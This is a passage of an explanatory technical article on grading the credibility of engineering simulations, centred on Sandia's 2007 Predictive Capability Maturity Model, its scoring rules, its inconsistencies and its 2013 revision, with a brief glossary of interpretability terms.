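# Maturity scoring of simulation credibility, from Sandia's Predictive Capability Maturity Model to a rubric for interpretability claims

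## Why simulations are graded, and the terms the grades use

An engineering simulation is a computer calculation of how a physical system will behave under chosen conditions, based on the equations that govern the system. Simulations shorten design work, replace some prototypes and let engineers study conditions that nobody can reproduce in a test. Since the early 2000s, several organisations have drawn up scales for grading the evidence behind these calculations. A grade on one of these scales, called a maturity level, ranks how complete and rigorous the evidence is, not how accurate the simulation is. The best known scale is the Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM), which Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, published in 2007.

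The problem is unusually stark for weapons laboratories, which have had to certify the US nuclear stockpile every year since 1992 without full-scale testing, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Smaller tests are also scarce. Mullins (2016), in a set of course slides for Sandia engineers titled *An Introduction to Verification, Validation and Uncertainty Quantification*, explains that rules forbid some tests, crash tests cost too much, fuel fires harm the environment, and the laboratory has few units to spare. The person who signs the certificate therefore relies heavily on computed results.

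Kaizer (2013), in *Fundamental Theory of Scientific Computer Simulation Review*, a dissertation by an engineer at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, splits the signer's question into how trustworthy the results are and how trustworthy they need to be for this purpose. The same simulation may be used for a low-stakes study and later for a safety case, so the trustworthiness required can change even when the results don't. Kaizer also says a reviewer can start by assuming the simulation is right until evidence turns up against it, or wrong until evidence supports it. The second attitude is the scientific one, but it takes so many resources that reviewers usually mix the two.

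In *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation*, Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano (2007) draw on two decades of risk studies on reactors and buried nuclear waste, from which they learned that several separate kinds of evidence matter and that any one of them can be missing. They report hearing colleagues argue that a simulation with more detailed physics must predict better, or that a particular scientist's results are beyond question. They reject the first claim outright. They grant the value of good people but doubt that a few of them are enough for a large analysis.

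### A bracket under load

Suppose a steel bracket holds an instrument inside an aircraft, and its designers want to know whether a hard landing will bend it permanently. In this invented example, the landing would press on the bracket with 700 newtons, but the designers' test rig can apply only 500. The steel deforms permanently wherever the stress exceeds 250 megapascals (MPa). Peak stress is therefore the quantity of interest, meaning the output on which the decision depends. Sandia's term for it is "system response quantity". The context of use is the specific question, system and conditions for which the designers need the result. Here, it is whether this bracket will bend permanently in this landing.

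Oberkampf and colleagues distinguish three kinds of model that are often confused in everyday speech. The conceptual model is a set of choices about what matters. Here the designers keep the arm, the rounded corner and the bolts, and leave out vibration and paint. The mathematical model expresses those choices as equations, in this case the equations of elasticity, along with the properties of the steel and the conditions at its edges (no movement at the bolts, 700 newtons at the tip). No simple formula gives the peak stress in such a shape, so the engineers need a computational model, which divides the bracket into a mesh of small cells and replaces the equations with arithmetic on the cells. The arithmetic doesn't have to be done by a machine. Kaizer dates modern simulation to 1911, when Lewis Fry Richardson calculated the stresses in a dam using rooms full of human computers. One of the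 quickest did about 2,000 operations a week.

Code verification is the check that the software correctly implements its algorithms, usually against problems with known answers. A plain straight beam, fixed at one end and loaded at the other, is such a problem. Beam theory gives its peak stress as

σ = 6FL / (bh²),

where F is the load, L the length, b the width and h the thickness. Agreement on one beam is weak evidence, though. Practitioners therefore refine the mesh in steps and check that the error shrinks at the rate that theory predicts for the algorithm. In a test that Mullins shows, the error should have fallen with the third power of the cell size. The observed power was 2.93 on a mesh of quadrilaterals and only 2.18 on one of the triangular meshes, a shortfall that a single comparison could easily have missed. Coverage is the other worry. For one heat-conduction example the same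 slides put test coverage at 68 per cent of the code's features, and at 36 per cent once pairs of features working together count as well.

A correct program can still give a poor answer on a particular run, and estimating the error in that one answer is solution verification. The engineers compute the bracket on three meshes, halving the cell size each time, and get peak stresses of 162, 198 and 207 MPa. The steps between them, 36 and then 9, shrink by a factor of four, which is how a method with second-order accuracy should behave. Richardson extrapolation, named after the same Richardson, uses that pattern to estimate where the sequence is heading:

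207 + (207 − 198) / (2² − 1) = 210 MPa.

The result from the finest mesh is thus about 3 MPa too low, and we can estimate this error without knowing the true answer. Oberkampf and colleagues put human error under the same heading, because a mistake in an input file spoils a result as surely as a coarse mesh does. A full system analysis can involve tens of geometry files and thousands of fasteners or welds.

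Validation measures how closely the model agrees with observations of the real system. Stress in this model rises in proportion to load, so the prediction at the rig's 500 newtons is 150 MPa. The engineers load several brackets and measure 158 MPa, so the prediction is about 5 per cent low. That finding depends on both kinds of verification, because errors can hide each other. If the equations overstated the stress by 10 MPa and a coarse mesh understated it by 10 MPa, the agreement would look perfect. Oberkampf and colleagues say that validation really concerns the mathematical model, and that the usual assumption of negligible numerical error is "commonly unfounded".

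Going further, from 500 newtons to 700, is prediction in the strict sense, a claim about conditions for which nobody has validated the model. The model gives some grounds for that claim if its equations express physical laws, but none if it is only a curve fitted to the rig data. The Sandia paper warns against using such a purely empirical model outside the range of its data.

Uncertainty quantification means identifying the sources of uncertainty and carrying them through to the prediction. Suppose the thickness varies from one bracket to the next by up to 2 per cent either way. This is aleatory uncertainty, natural variation that more measurement will describe better but will not remove. The landing load has a single value, which the designers put at 700 newtons, but nobody has measured it and it could lie anywhere between 630 and 770. This is epistemic uncertainty, a lack of knowledge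 that one good measurement would reduce. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Verifying and Validating Simulation Models* separates both from error in the sense of bias, such as the 5 per cent on the rig. Since stress falls roughly with the square of thickness, the prediction runs from about 182 to 241 MPa. Correcting the upper figure for the bias raises it to 253, just above the limit.

Confusing the two kinds of uncertainty can make a design look safer than it is. An analyst who treats the unknown load as random, with every value in the range equally likely, will calculate that well under 1 per cent of brackets bend. That figure is an average over all the possible loads, but the actual load has a single value. If it is 630 newtons, no brackets will bend. If it is 770, roughly one in six will, assuming that thicknesses are spread evenly over their range.

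A model is adequate if it is good enough for a given decision. Here the predicted range straddles the limit, so the designers cannot tell from the model whether the stress will exceed it. If they doubled the thickness, the peak stress would drop to about a quarter, and the same model with the same percentage errors would be adequate. The strength of the bracket is a separate issue, since an accurate model may correctly predict that the part will fail.

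Other sources define these terms differently. The National Research Council's *Model Validation and Prediction* (2012) includes adequacy in validation, which it defines as assessing whether the real quantity of interest falls within some tolerance of the prediction, with the tolerance set by the intended use. The US Department of Defense defined the term more broadly still. A "validated" model had to be accurate, have a defined domain of use and meet the accuracy requirement across that domain, and it could even be compared with another computer code or expert opinion. Oberkampf and colleagues thought this breadth caused misunderstandings between the people presenting results and the people using them, and the scales that existed by 2007 gave this view some support.

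### The scales before 2007

Work on the Capability Maturity Model, one of the oldest of these scales, began in 1987 with the aim of improving software quality. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University later developed its successor, the Capability Maturity Model Integration. Both grade the processes an organisation uses to produce software, rather than simulations. The successor includes "verification" and "validation", but it defines verification as confirming that a product meets its specification, and validation as confirming that the product does its job in its intended setting. Oberkampf and colleagues found those definitions of little use for simulation. Kaizer's reason is that commercial software has to satisfy customers, whereas a simulation can be judged only against nature.

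NASA pioneered the nine Technology Readiness Levels in the late 1980s to lower the risk of buying immature technology. Levels 1 to 3 run from basic principles, through a formulated concept, to an experimental proof of concept. At level 4 the components work together in a laboratory, and at level 5 they do so in a realistic environment. A prototype works in a relevant environment at level 6 and in an operational one at level 7. At level 8 the system is finished and qualified, and at level 9 it has completed successful missions. The scale suits hardware because an inspector can examine what each level describes. Researchers who tried to adapt it to simulation software concluded that it would need significant changes.

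In 2003 and 2005, Harmon and Youngblood described a grading scheme designed specifically for simulation. It grades five elements of the validation process (an element is a separately graded part of an assessment): the conceptual model, the verification results, the reference for comparison, the validation criteria and the simulation results. Each element is graded on the same six levels. From lowest to highest, these are having no idea of the maturity; "It works, trust me"; representing the right things; representing them completely enough; representing them accurately enough; and being confident that the simulation is valid.

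Logan and Nitta, who worked on certifying the nuclear stockpile, proposed a verification meter and a validation meter. On the verification meter, a code starts at "It has a name", moves up to "It has a new name", and then gets a user's manual and version control. The later steps depend on how much of the code has passed its tests. The validation meter starts with a code that runs its first time step, passes through "blind trust in the result", and ends at a fully validated model with negligible uncertainty. The Sandia report describes both as ten-point scales, although it lists eleven steps for one and twelve for the other. The jokes are fair, because some codes had little evidence behind them. But the validation meter ranks different kinds of things on one scale. One of its steps, a mesh-resolved solution, belongs to solution verification, while negligible uncertainty is a property of the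 answer.

A Sandia group under Martin Pilch took a different approach in 2004, using a table of nine elements and four levels of formality. Each element had its own criteria, so the same level meant something different for solution verification than for uncertainty quantification. Kaizer regards the table as the first scale to cover a whole simulation, and the PCMM grew out of it.

Oberkampf and colleagues tried to use the earlier approaches and concluded that their main failing was a lack of interpretability, meaning that a reader could not tell what a grade meant or what to do with it. They traced this to confusion over whether assessors were grading the quality of the process or the quality of the results. Harmon and Youngblood's levels include both "It works, trust me", which describes the state of the evidence, and "accurate enough", which judges the answer for a particular use. Strong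 evidence can show that a model is poor. For example, the bracket's designers might run an exemplary set of tests and learn from them that their model is 30 per cent off.

They chose to grade only the evidence and to leave adequacy to be judged afterwards. Pilch (2007), in *Verification & Validation*, slides for a talk to the tyre maker Goodyear that March, had already described the aim as measuring "process maturity (not adequacy of results)". They expected some users to want adequacy in the score, since it would seem to make decisions easier, and they acknowledged that it may be the most important issue for a decision. They kept it out because accuracy requirements change with budgets, deadlines and the decision-maker's appetite for risk, and a grade that changed with them would be hard to interpret. The argument seems sound, but it means that a maturity score helps answer only the first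 of Kaizer's two questions, and only indirectly. Not everyone who builds such scales has followed this advice. Stafford, Provost and Jones (2025), in *Model validation levels*, propose a single number from zero to nine for a model's validity in a given use.

### Terms for claims about neural networks

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal parts and their interactions, and its claims raise the same question of how much evidence supports them. A network turns an input into an output by passing numbers, called activations, through layers of components. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this word is a person's name", that researchers can identify from a pattern in the activations. A circuit is a subset of the network's components said to carry out a particular behaviour, and a surrogate is a simpler or more readable model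 used in place of the original. The faithfulness of a circuit or surrogate is the degree to which it reproduces the original network's behaviour or computation. Researchers test such claims largely by intervening on the network. In ablation, they remove a component's contribution, for instance by setting its activations to zero or to their average, and measure how the output changes. In activation patching, they run the network on two inputs, copy chosen activations from the first run into the second, and measure how far the second run's output shifts towards the first's.

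## Sandia's Predictive Capability Maturity Model of 2007

The PCMM that Oberkampf and colleagues published in October 2007 grades a simulation effort on six elements: the geometry of the model, its physics, code verification, solution verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification, which includes analysing which inputs affect the result most. Each element gets a maturity level from 0 to 3, so an assessment produces six scores rather than one. The scores describe one effort, for one context of use, at the time of the assessment. Assessors should give no credit for unfinished work, even if it is nearly done, and should not choose scores to look good in a programme review. Oberkampf and colleagues had in mind large codes that solve partial differential equations, like those used to calculate the bracket's stresses. Sandia has since revised the scheme, and *Development of a Fourth Generation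 Predictive Capability Maturity Model* (Hills, Witkowski and colleagues, 2013) describes a much later version.

At level 0, analysts rely on their own judgement and experience and make most choices for convenience. At level 1, somebody has informally assessed how accurate and complete the work is. Part of that assessment is formal at level 2, and all of it is at level 3. Higher levels also require more and better evidence. Documentation, traceability and reproducibility do not count towards a level, because Oberkampf and colleagues regard them as proof that the evidence exists, not as a measure of its quality. Independent reviewers at level 3 would struggle to work without records, but a level 2 score might rest on work that nobody outside the team can trace. Swiler and Knupp are stricter in their Sandia conference paper, *Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM)*, where they call the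 PCMM a communication tool that must include a discussion of the supporting evidence.

### The six elements and their levels

The table below condenses the 24 cells of the original, each of which lists a few conditions called descriptors. It omits three descriptors that recur in every row: judgement alone at level 0, some peer review at level 2, and independent peer review at level 3. In the table, a separate-effects test examines one component or phenomenon, such as a single bolted joint under vibration. An integral-effects test examines the complete system, or something close to it, with the phenomena acting together. Calibration means adjusting a model's parameters until its output matches measurements.

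| Element | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation and geometry | Little or no detail of the system | Major parts defined, with heavy simplification | Major parts and some minor ones well defined, with few simplifications | All parts as built, including gaps and fasteners |
| Physics and material models | Unknown or purely empirical models, with no coupling | Some physics-based models, calibrated on related systems; little coupling | Physics-based models of all important processes; much calibration; one-way coupling | Physics-based models throughout; little calibration; sound basis for extrapolation; two-way coupling |
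| Code verification | Minimal testing and little software quality control | Controlled code, routine software tests, a few benchmark comparisons | Measured convergence rates for some algorithms; benchmarks for some features | Measured convergence rates for all important algorithms; rigorous benchmarks for all important features |
| Solution verification | Numerical error unknown or large | Rough idea of numerical error; analysts check their own inputs and outputs | Numerical error small, by calculation, for some outputs; independent check of inputs and outputs | Numerical error small for all important outputs; independent analysts reproduce the important runs |
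| Validation | Few or no comparisons with measurements | Measured accuracy for outputs of indirect relevance; experimental uncertainty large or unknown | Measured accuracy for some key outputs; good knowledge of uncertainty in most separate-effects tests, poor in integral ones | Measured accuracy for all important outputs in directly relevant conditions; good knowledge of uncertainty in all tests |
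| Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity | One value per input; no treatment of uncertainty | Both kinds of uncertainty carried through together; informal sensitivity studies; many strong assumptions | The two kinds kept apart; sensitivity to most parameters calculated; known propagation error; some strong assumptions | Full treatment of both kinds; sensitivity to parameters and models; small propagation error; no significant assumptions |

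The geometry element concerns what the analysts have left out or simplified. A level 1 model gives the dimensions of the major components but ignores details such as gaps, changes of material and surface finish. A level 2 model also includes important imperfections from assembly, wear or damage. At level 3 the model matches the object as built, or as it now exists, down to the scale that matters for the chosen physics. (In an electrical simulation, the circuit diagram takes the place of the shape.) Progress in this element is easy to show. *Measuring and Communicating Progress in Predictive Capability*, a set of conference slides (Pilch, 2006), compares a structural model from ten years earlier, which had 200 degrees of freedom (the separate numbers the computer has to solve for), with a then-current one that had more than 10 million.

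Those slides contain an early draft of the PCMM table, in which analysts could reach the top column with a simpler geometry if they justified it by comparison with the most detailed one. Suppose the bracket's designers had modelled every thread on the bolts, found the same peak stress, and gone back to their plain model. Under the draft they would have received full credit. Under the 2007 wording they get it only if the assessor agrees that threads fall below the relevant scale. The change looks like a step backwards, because the same authors reject the idea that more detail means better prediction, and a tested simplification is better evidence than untested detail.

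The physics element covers how far the models express physical laws, how much calibration they need, how far the analysts extrapolate from their data, and how well the models couple interacting phenomena. Pilch illustrates low fidelity with a structure hit by a blast. The analysts run a blast test, adjust the model's overall stiffness and damping until it matches, and then use it to predict the response in service. The adjusted values stand in for physics that is missing or unknown. In a higher-fidelity version, the analysts model the joints and the protective foam, check each model against its own separate-effects tests, and keep the blast test for validation.

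In the 2007 levels, Oberkampf and colleagues also credit a model calibrated on separate-effects tests with more predictive capability than one calibrated on integral tests, even if both agree equally well with measurements. Tuning a model on the complete system can hide an error in one part behind an opposite error in another. At Level 2, analysts may adjust an input, such as the stiffness of the steel, but may not tune the quantity of interest itself, for example by multiplying every predicted stress by 1.05. Level 2 requires only one-way coupling, so a model may let heat soften the steel without letting the deformation affect the flow of heat. Level 3 requires two-way coupling.

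Code verification combines tests of the algorithms with ordinary software quality control, such as managing changes to the code and rerunning old tests after each change. At level 1, the team regularly runs such tests, which cover a high percentage of the lines of code. It makes few benchmark comparisons and uses them to measure only the size of the error. At level 2, the team measures how quickly the error shrinks as the mesh gets finer for some of the algorithms, and at level 3 it does this for all the important ones.

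How much a team has tested depends on what it counts. Pilch gives an example with ten features spread over two codes. Unit tests, which check small pieces of software in isolation, cover eight of the ten, or 80 per cent. Three larger verification tests cover all ten between them, in groups of four, two and four. But features can also fail in combination, and ten features form 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 different combinations, counting each feature alone as one. The three tests cover

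(2⁴ − 1) + (2² − 1) + (2⁴ − 1) = 15 + 3 + 15 = 33

of these, or about 3.2 per cent. In the 2006 draft the top column required significant coverage of features and their interactions. The 2007 table mentions only the important features, although the accompanying text gives two-way coupling between physical processes as an example of one. The change makes level 3 reachable, since no team could test a thousand combinations rigorously, but it leaves the assessor to decide which combinations are important.

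The evidence for solution verification covers numerical error and human error. For numerical error, level 1 requires only a study of how the result changes with the mesh. In one of Pilch's examples, switching to the finer of two meshes changed the predicted shock response by up to 5 per cent in either direction. Level 2 requires a quantitative estimate of the error, such as the one Richardson extrapolation gave for the bracket, and the estimated error must be small for some outputs and some conditions. At level 3 it must be small for every important output over the whole range of conditions. For human error, the analysts check their own input and output files at level 1. Colleagues with some independence check them at level 2, and at level 3 other analysts repeat the important simulations with the same software.

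Validation evidence usually builds up from simple tests to complicated ones. In Pilch's example of a jointed structure, the analysts measure the properties of a joint, then validate the model on a single joint, on a jointed structure, on a mock-up that includes a foam-embedded object, and finally on the full system. The tests become fewer as they become more complex. In the 2006 draft, qualitative comparisons were enough for the second column, but the 2007 version requires quantitative ones from level 1 upwards. Level 3 also requires that most predictions of integral tests, and some of separate-effects tests, be "blind", so that the analysts cannot adjust the model to a result they have already seen. This condition appears in the text but not in the table. A team can reach level 3 even if its model agrees poorly with the tests, because the grade depends on how carefully the team measured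 the disagreement.

For uncertainty quantification, a team at level 0 runs the simulation with one value for each input, perhaps adding a few informal "what if" runs. At level 1 it carries uncertainties through the calculation but mixes natural variation with lack of knowledge, the mistake that made the bracket look safer than it was. It also makes strong assumptions, for instance that most inputs follow a bell curve and vary independently. At level 2 the team keeps the two kinds of uncertainty separate throughout the calculation and estimates the error that its sampling adds. Pilch illustrates this error with two sets of runs that start from different random seeds and give different answers because they use too few samples. Level 3 adds uncertainty about the form of the model. Analysts can sometimes estimate this by running a rival model of the same process, although the more reliable of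 the two may take too much computing time to run often.

None of the six elements measures whether the analysts are simulating the right accident. *Predictive Capability in Computational Science and Engineering* (Oberkampf, April 2007) listed seven things whose maturity engineers should measure, with the identification of scenarios first. He argued that predictive capability depends less on the number of cells in a mesh than on answering three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what would follow. By October, physics and geometry had become separate elements, sensitivity analysis had been combined with uncertainty quantification, and scenarios were no longer a separate element. Uncertainty about scenarios still counts as an input uncertainty, but assessors now start from a specification that includes the environment in which the system must work. Six scores of 3 for a simulated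 hard landing therefore don't show whether something worse could happen to the bracket.

### Scoring rules

Oberkampf and colleagues want each element scored by people who know it in detail. Sometimes the project manager knows enough to score all six, so the assessors are often insiders. The authors try to keep them objective by telling them to score with little or no regard to what the project needs. The peer review at levels 2 and 3 covers the simulation work, and the authors prescribe no separate review of the scores. In early trials, the assessors were generally unfamiliar with many of the concepts in the table. The authors reasonably count what these people learned as one of the scheme's main benefits, but the assessors' unfamiliarity is also a reason to treat a team's first scores with caution.

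To reach a level, an effort must satisfy the descriptor for that level and those for all lower levels in the same row. This rule can't be applied literally, because some descriptors exclude each other. For example, only the analysts check their input files at level 1, while somebody independent checks them at level 2. A team also mixes the two kinds of uncertainty at level 1 but separates them at level 2. The sensible reading is that a lower descriptor sets a minimum, which better work of the same kind also satisfies.

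Many efforts in the early trials met only some of the descriptors at a level, so assessors may give fractional scores, in tenths. An effort that meets all the level 1 descriptors and half of those at level 2 gets 1.5. The descriptors are unweighted. Level 2 of code verification has three, so a team that lacks only the peer review and a team that lacks only the convergence tests could both claim about 1.7.

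The last rule links the rows. Validation and uncertainty quantification may score at most two levels above the lower of the two verification scores, and the assessors must therefore score verification first. If C and S are the scores for code and solution verification, and V and U those for validation and uncertainty quantification, then

V ≤ min(C, S) + 2 and U ≤ min(C, S) + 2.

No score can exceed 3, so the cap of min(C, S) + 2 has an effect only when min(C, S) is less than 1. With whole-number scores, this happens only when either verification score is 0, which makes the cap 2. With fractional scores, the cap is 2.5 if the lower verification score is 0.5.

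The cap is a weak safeguard. The authors introduced it because validation depends on assumptions about numerical error that they had often found to be false. Yet a team with a 0 for solution verification, whose numerical errors are unknown or large, may still receive a 2 for validation, even if its simulation agreed with experiment only because two errors cancelled, as in the bracket example. The cap has no effect once both verification scores reach 1, which takes only a rough idea of the numerical error and a few benchmark comparisons. The 2007 report includes six sets of assessed scores as illustrations, and the cap changes none of them.

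### A worked example

In the main illustration, the assessors give a project the scores [1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 0], in the order of the table above. The project then uses the same 24 descriptions to specify the scores it needs, [2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 3]. The gap for each element is the required score minus the assessed one, or zero if the assessed score is higher. A gap of zero is green, up to one level is yellow, up to two is pink, and up to three is red.

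| Element | Assessed | Required | Gap | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation and geometry | 1 | 2 | 1 | Yellow |
| Physics and material models | 2 | 2 | 0 | Green |
| Code verification | 1 | 1 | 0 | Green |
| Solution verification | 0 | 2 | 2 | Pink |
| Validation | 1 | 2 | 1 | Yellow |
| Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity | 0 | 3 | 3 | Red |

The project has to raise solution verification from 0 to at least 1 before uncertainty quantification, the red row, can reach its target. Until then, the cap limits uncertainty quantification to a score of 2, however good the work is. The cap does some good here by putting the tasks in a sensible order, since a manager going by the colours alone would probably fund uncertainty quantification next. The target itself is odd, though, because it calls for a comprehensive treatment of uncertainty from a code at level 1 of code verification,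 where nobody needs to have measured a convergence rate. The rules permit this because the lower of the two required verification scores is 1, which sets the cap at 3.

Oberkampf and colleagues found that establishing what maturity a project requires was difficult but useful, because it started conversations between the people who build a simulation and the people who use it. These conversations mattered most when the users were not paying for the simulation. Costs also rise steeply with each level, so asking for level 3 everywhere is expensive. Comparing required maturity with actual maturity can also expose problems outside the software. In the US nuclear weapons programme for advanced simulation, one of the most common and damaging problems was that validation experiments and computations ran on separate plans or schedules. A validation score that stays at 1 while the other scores rise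 would reveal such a problem.

The authors strongly advise against combining the scores into one number, and compare an average to rating a chain by the average strength of its links. They also expect that managers will insist on a summary. If so, they want three numbers to stay together: the minimum, the mean and the maximum. For the assessed scores these are

minimum = 0, mean = (1 + 2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 0) / 6 ≈ 0.83, maximum = 2.

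The required scores have a minimum of 1, a mean of 2 and a maximum of 3. A larger example covers a system of four subsystems, which has 24 scores, some of them fractions. They add up to 25.5, so the mean is about 1.1, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 2. The minimum is meant to alert a decision-maker, who can then ask what lies behind it. Someone must keep the full table to answer that question, because the three summary numbers do not identify the weak element or its subsystem.

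### Maturity, accuracy and adequacy

Users of early versions of the PCMM commonly took a rising score to mean that the predictions had become more accurate. Oberkampf and colleagues counter this with an example about welds. Suppose the project above, which has never studied its uncertainties, now runs many simulations instead of one and finds that variation in the strength of welded joints has a large effect on one component. Its uncertainty quantification score rises from 0 to 1, which makes the scores [1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 1] and raises the mean from 0.83 to 1.

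The predictions are exactly as accurate as before, but the decision-maker now has an estimate of how far the quantity of interest could vary with weld strength, where previously there may have been none. If the new range reaches into the region where the component fails, the maturity score would be higher even though the decision-maker would have good reason to trust the component less. According to the paper, accuracy should improve in most cases as scores improve, but the two do not correspond one to one. The paper gives no data on how closely they are related.

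They discuss one apparent exception. Levels 2 and 3 of solution verification require the numerical error to be small, so these grades depend partly on accuracy. They answer that this is a different kind of accuracy, namely how closely the computed numbers match the exact solution of the model's equations. Without it, nobody can tell whether a validation test compares nature with the model's physics or with a mixture of physics and numerical error. The answer is sound, since a simulation can solve its equations almost perfectly, earn a 3 for solution verification, and still disagree badly with experiments.

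The geometry and physics elements fit the principle less well, and the report does not discuss this problem. These two rows measure the model itself more than the evidence about it. A team that adds every fastener to its mesh moves up the geometry row after an independent review, whether or not the fasteners affect the quantity of interest. The other four rows give more information about how well the simulation has been tested.

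Meeting the required scores does not establish that a simulation is adequate. In the worked example, those scores set the maturity that the project wants to reach, but they set no limit on the error in the quantity of interest. A project could meet every required score while the predicted range still straddled the failure limit, as it did for the bracket. The history of the last row shows that this separation of maturity from adequacy was deliberate. In the 2006 draft the row was titled "QMU and Sensitivities". QMU stands for quantification of margins and uncertainties, the weapons laboratories' term for comparing predicted with required performance. The upper columns of the row required formal estimates of the margin, which is the distance between the two. The October 2007 version dropped margins from the row and kept only uncertainties. Oberkampf and colleagues now treat maturity as one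 of many factors to consider when judging a margin, and say that it could influence confidence in the estimate.

### Two inconsistencies in the 2007 text

The PCMM began as a scale of risk tolerance. Pilch's 2006 draft had four unnumbered columns. The first was for people with a high tolerance for risk, such as those doing scoping studies, and the second was for those with some tolerance, as in design support. The third was for the risk-averse, who use simulations to support the qualification of a part (the formal demonstration that it is fit for service), and the fourth was for the highly risk-averse, who base the qualification on simulation. Six months later, in the Goodyear slides, *Verification & Validation* (Pilch, 2007), the columns had low- and high-consequence headings and scores of 0, 2, 4 and 6, though later slides in the same talk still used the risk-tolerance labels.

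In October Oberkampf and colleagues argued against any scale that depends on risk. Estimating how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do is difficult and costly for a complex system, and a grade that included such estimates would be hard to interpret. Tolerance for risk also varies widely among decision-makers and is hard to quantify. Calling a risk tolerable means comparing it with a requirement, and they wanted to keep requirements out of the assessment. Yet the headings above their 24 cells run from "Low Consequence" to "High-Consequence", and the example uses are almost the same as in 2006. They mention a common definition of risk that has consequence as one of its two components, although they call that definition incorrect.

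The damage is limited, because no cell mentions consequences and an assessor could score every row without seeing the headings. The authors also say that each level is "commonly appropriate" for a certain kind of system, which makes the headings rough suggestions for the required scores. But required scores belong to a later step. Because the headings are printed above the assessment table, a team with a high-consequence project may place itself in the right-hand columns before it has looked at its evidence. The drafts suggest that the headings are left over from the earlier design. Swiler and Knupp call the PCMM "a tool for managing risk", which need not conflict with the 2007 argument, since a score can inform a decision about risk without measuring the risk.

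The other inconsistency can change a score. According to the executive summary, an external peer review group has made some of the assessments at level 2, but according to the main text, an internal group has. The detailed descriptions of all six elements match the main text, since they accept an informal or internal review at level 2 and require the customer or outside reviewers only at level 3. The March slides also support internal review at level 2, because in Pilch's code verification row the team assesses its code against software standards internally in the third column, which became level 2, and externally in the fourth. The authors therefore almost certainly meant internal review. Level 1 is also unclear, because both general descriptions mention an internal review there but none of the level 1 cells does.

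A team could meet every technical condition for level 2 but have its work reviewed only by colleagues in its own organization. It would score 2 on all six elements under the detailed descriptions, but fall short of level 2 on all six under the executive summary, where an assessor who gives fractional scores might give it 1.7 or 1.8. A manager who had read only the summary would take a reported 2 to mean that outsiders had reviewed the work.

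## How Sandia used the model and rewrote it

Sandia's 2013 rewrite of the PCMM, its fourth generation, now requires an external review of every element at level 2, and at level 3 the reviewers must also certify the work. These peer review requirements look stricter, but an inspection of input files counts as "external" if anyone other than the analyst does it, so an immediate colleague might still qualify. Hills and colleagues, who produced the fourth generation, had come to think that better wording alone would not make the scores consistent.

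### Sub-elements and evidence, 2008 to 2011

Martin Pilch, one of the original authors, began the second generation in 2008. He divided the six elements into 25 sub-elements to make them clearer and more detailed. A single score for code verification, for example, had covered both controlling software changes and measuring convergence rates, and a team might do one well and the other badly. Sandia never published this version, which existed only as an undocumented spreadsheet.

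In the third generation, which Pilch and others described in an unpublished 2011 document, a level depended on the quality of the evidence that the team had addressed each sub-element. The change seems to be a response to the 2007 rule that documentation did not count towards a level. It also fits Swiler and Knupp's argument, made a year earlier, that the PCMM's purpose is to organise evidence.

In 2011, Pilch's group also rejected summary numbers. Oberkampf and colleagues had allowed managers a minimum, a mean and a maximum, but Pilch's group thought any index lost too much information and implied a formality that would probably mislead people. They instead used a radar plot (or Kiviat diagram), which has one spoke for each item and marks the score as a distance from the centre.

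Dean Dobranich, a Sandia analyst, built a spreadsheet tool for the third generation, and the teams that tried it liked it. Assessments still varied widely in their rigour, purpose and effect. For the 2013 fiscal year, Sandia's simulation programme therefore gave Hills and colleagues a formal milestone to improve the assessment process while keeping the third-generation text, and to try the result on three projects. They soon found the text too unclear to test a process with, so they rewrote it too. They drew the "sharp lesson" that Sandia had revised the table several times while nobody managed how people filled it in or used the results.

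### The 2013 review

All five authors had developed, carried out or reviewed assessments of this kind, and they also sought out some of the scheme's most vocal sceptics. They reported that some cells of the table were vague even to specialists in verification and validation. Sometimes one analyst filled in the table quickly, and sometimes analysts, developers and experimentalists agreed on the scores over a series of meetings. A manager could not tell from a score which process had produced it.

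When a team did the assessment, the main effect had been better communication within the team. Only a few application areas had seen better communication with the customer (the person who will use the results) or a change in the programme. Opinions ranged from gratitude for having learned a lot to "this was a waste of my time, my customer trusts me". People who had worked in teams were generally more positive than those who had worked alone.

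Hills and colleagues also describe what seemed to be an unwritten rule that a simulation had to reach level 2 before it could support the weapons programme. They call the rule incorrect, because simulations with some elements below level 2 often give decision-makers useful information. They had trouble explaining what a score meant for a customer's needs and deciding how to give one score to a simulation that models some physics well and some badly.

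The review gives no counts, so we can't tell how common the hurried one-person assessments were. But several of its authors had helped build the scheme they were criticising, which makes their criticisms more believable.

### Four trial assessments

Hills and colleagues revised the text and trained a pool of PCMM experts in six sessions totaling nine hours, continuing to revise the text during the training. They then tried the new version on four projects, one more than the milestone required. Each team held an introductory meeting before the assessment meetings listed below.

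| Project | Subject of the assessment | People | Assessment meetings | Earlier experience with the PCMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B61 captive carry | Aerodynamics of a B61 nuclear bomb while an aircraft carries it | 6 | 1, plus individual conversations | Medium |
| Thermal-mechanical safety | Safety of a complete system in events driven by heat | 8 | 1 | Medium |
| QASPR | Model of one type of transistor in a radiation environment, in two codes | 11 | 1, plus a follow-up | High |
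| Neutron tube | Model of a tube for a neutron generator | 9 | 2 | Medium |

Rider, Witkowski and Mousseau, in *UQ's Role in Modeling and Simulation Planning, Credibility and Assessment*, describe QASPR (Qualification Alternatives to the Sandia Pulsed Reactor) as an ambitious attempt to replace radiation tests of electronics with simulation. Hills and colleagues show the four sets of scores only in pictures of spreadsheets and radar plots. Their text doesn't discuss the scores and concentrates on what the teams learned and what they disliked.

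Two of the teams discovered work they had missed. The B61 team found a gap in its validation hierarchy, the planned series of tests from simple parts up to the full system, and saw that it needed better documentation everywhere. The QASPR analysts learned that checking their input and output files would be critical for qualifying parts, and that the project needed a more formal procedure for doing so. These results are modest, but they are the kind the PCMM's developers had hoped for.

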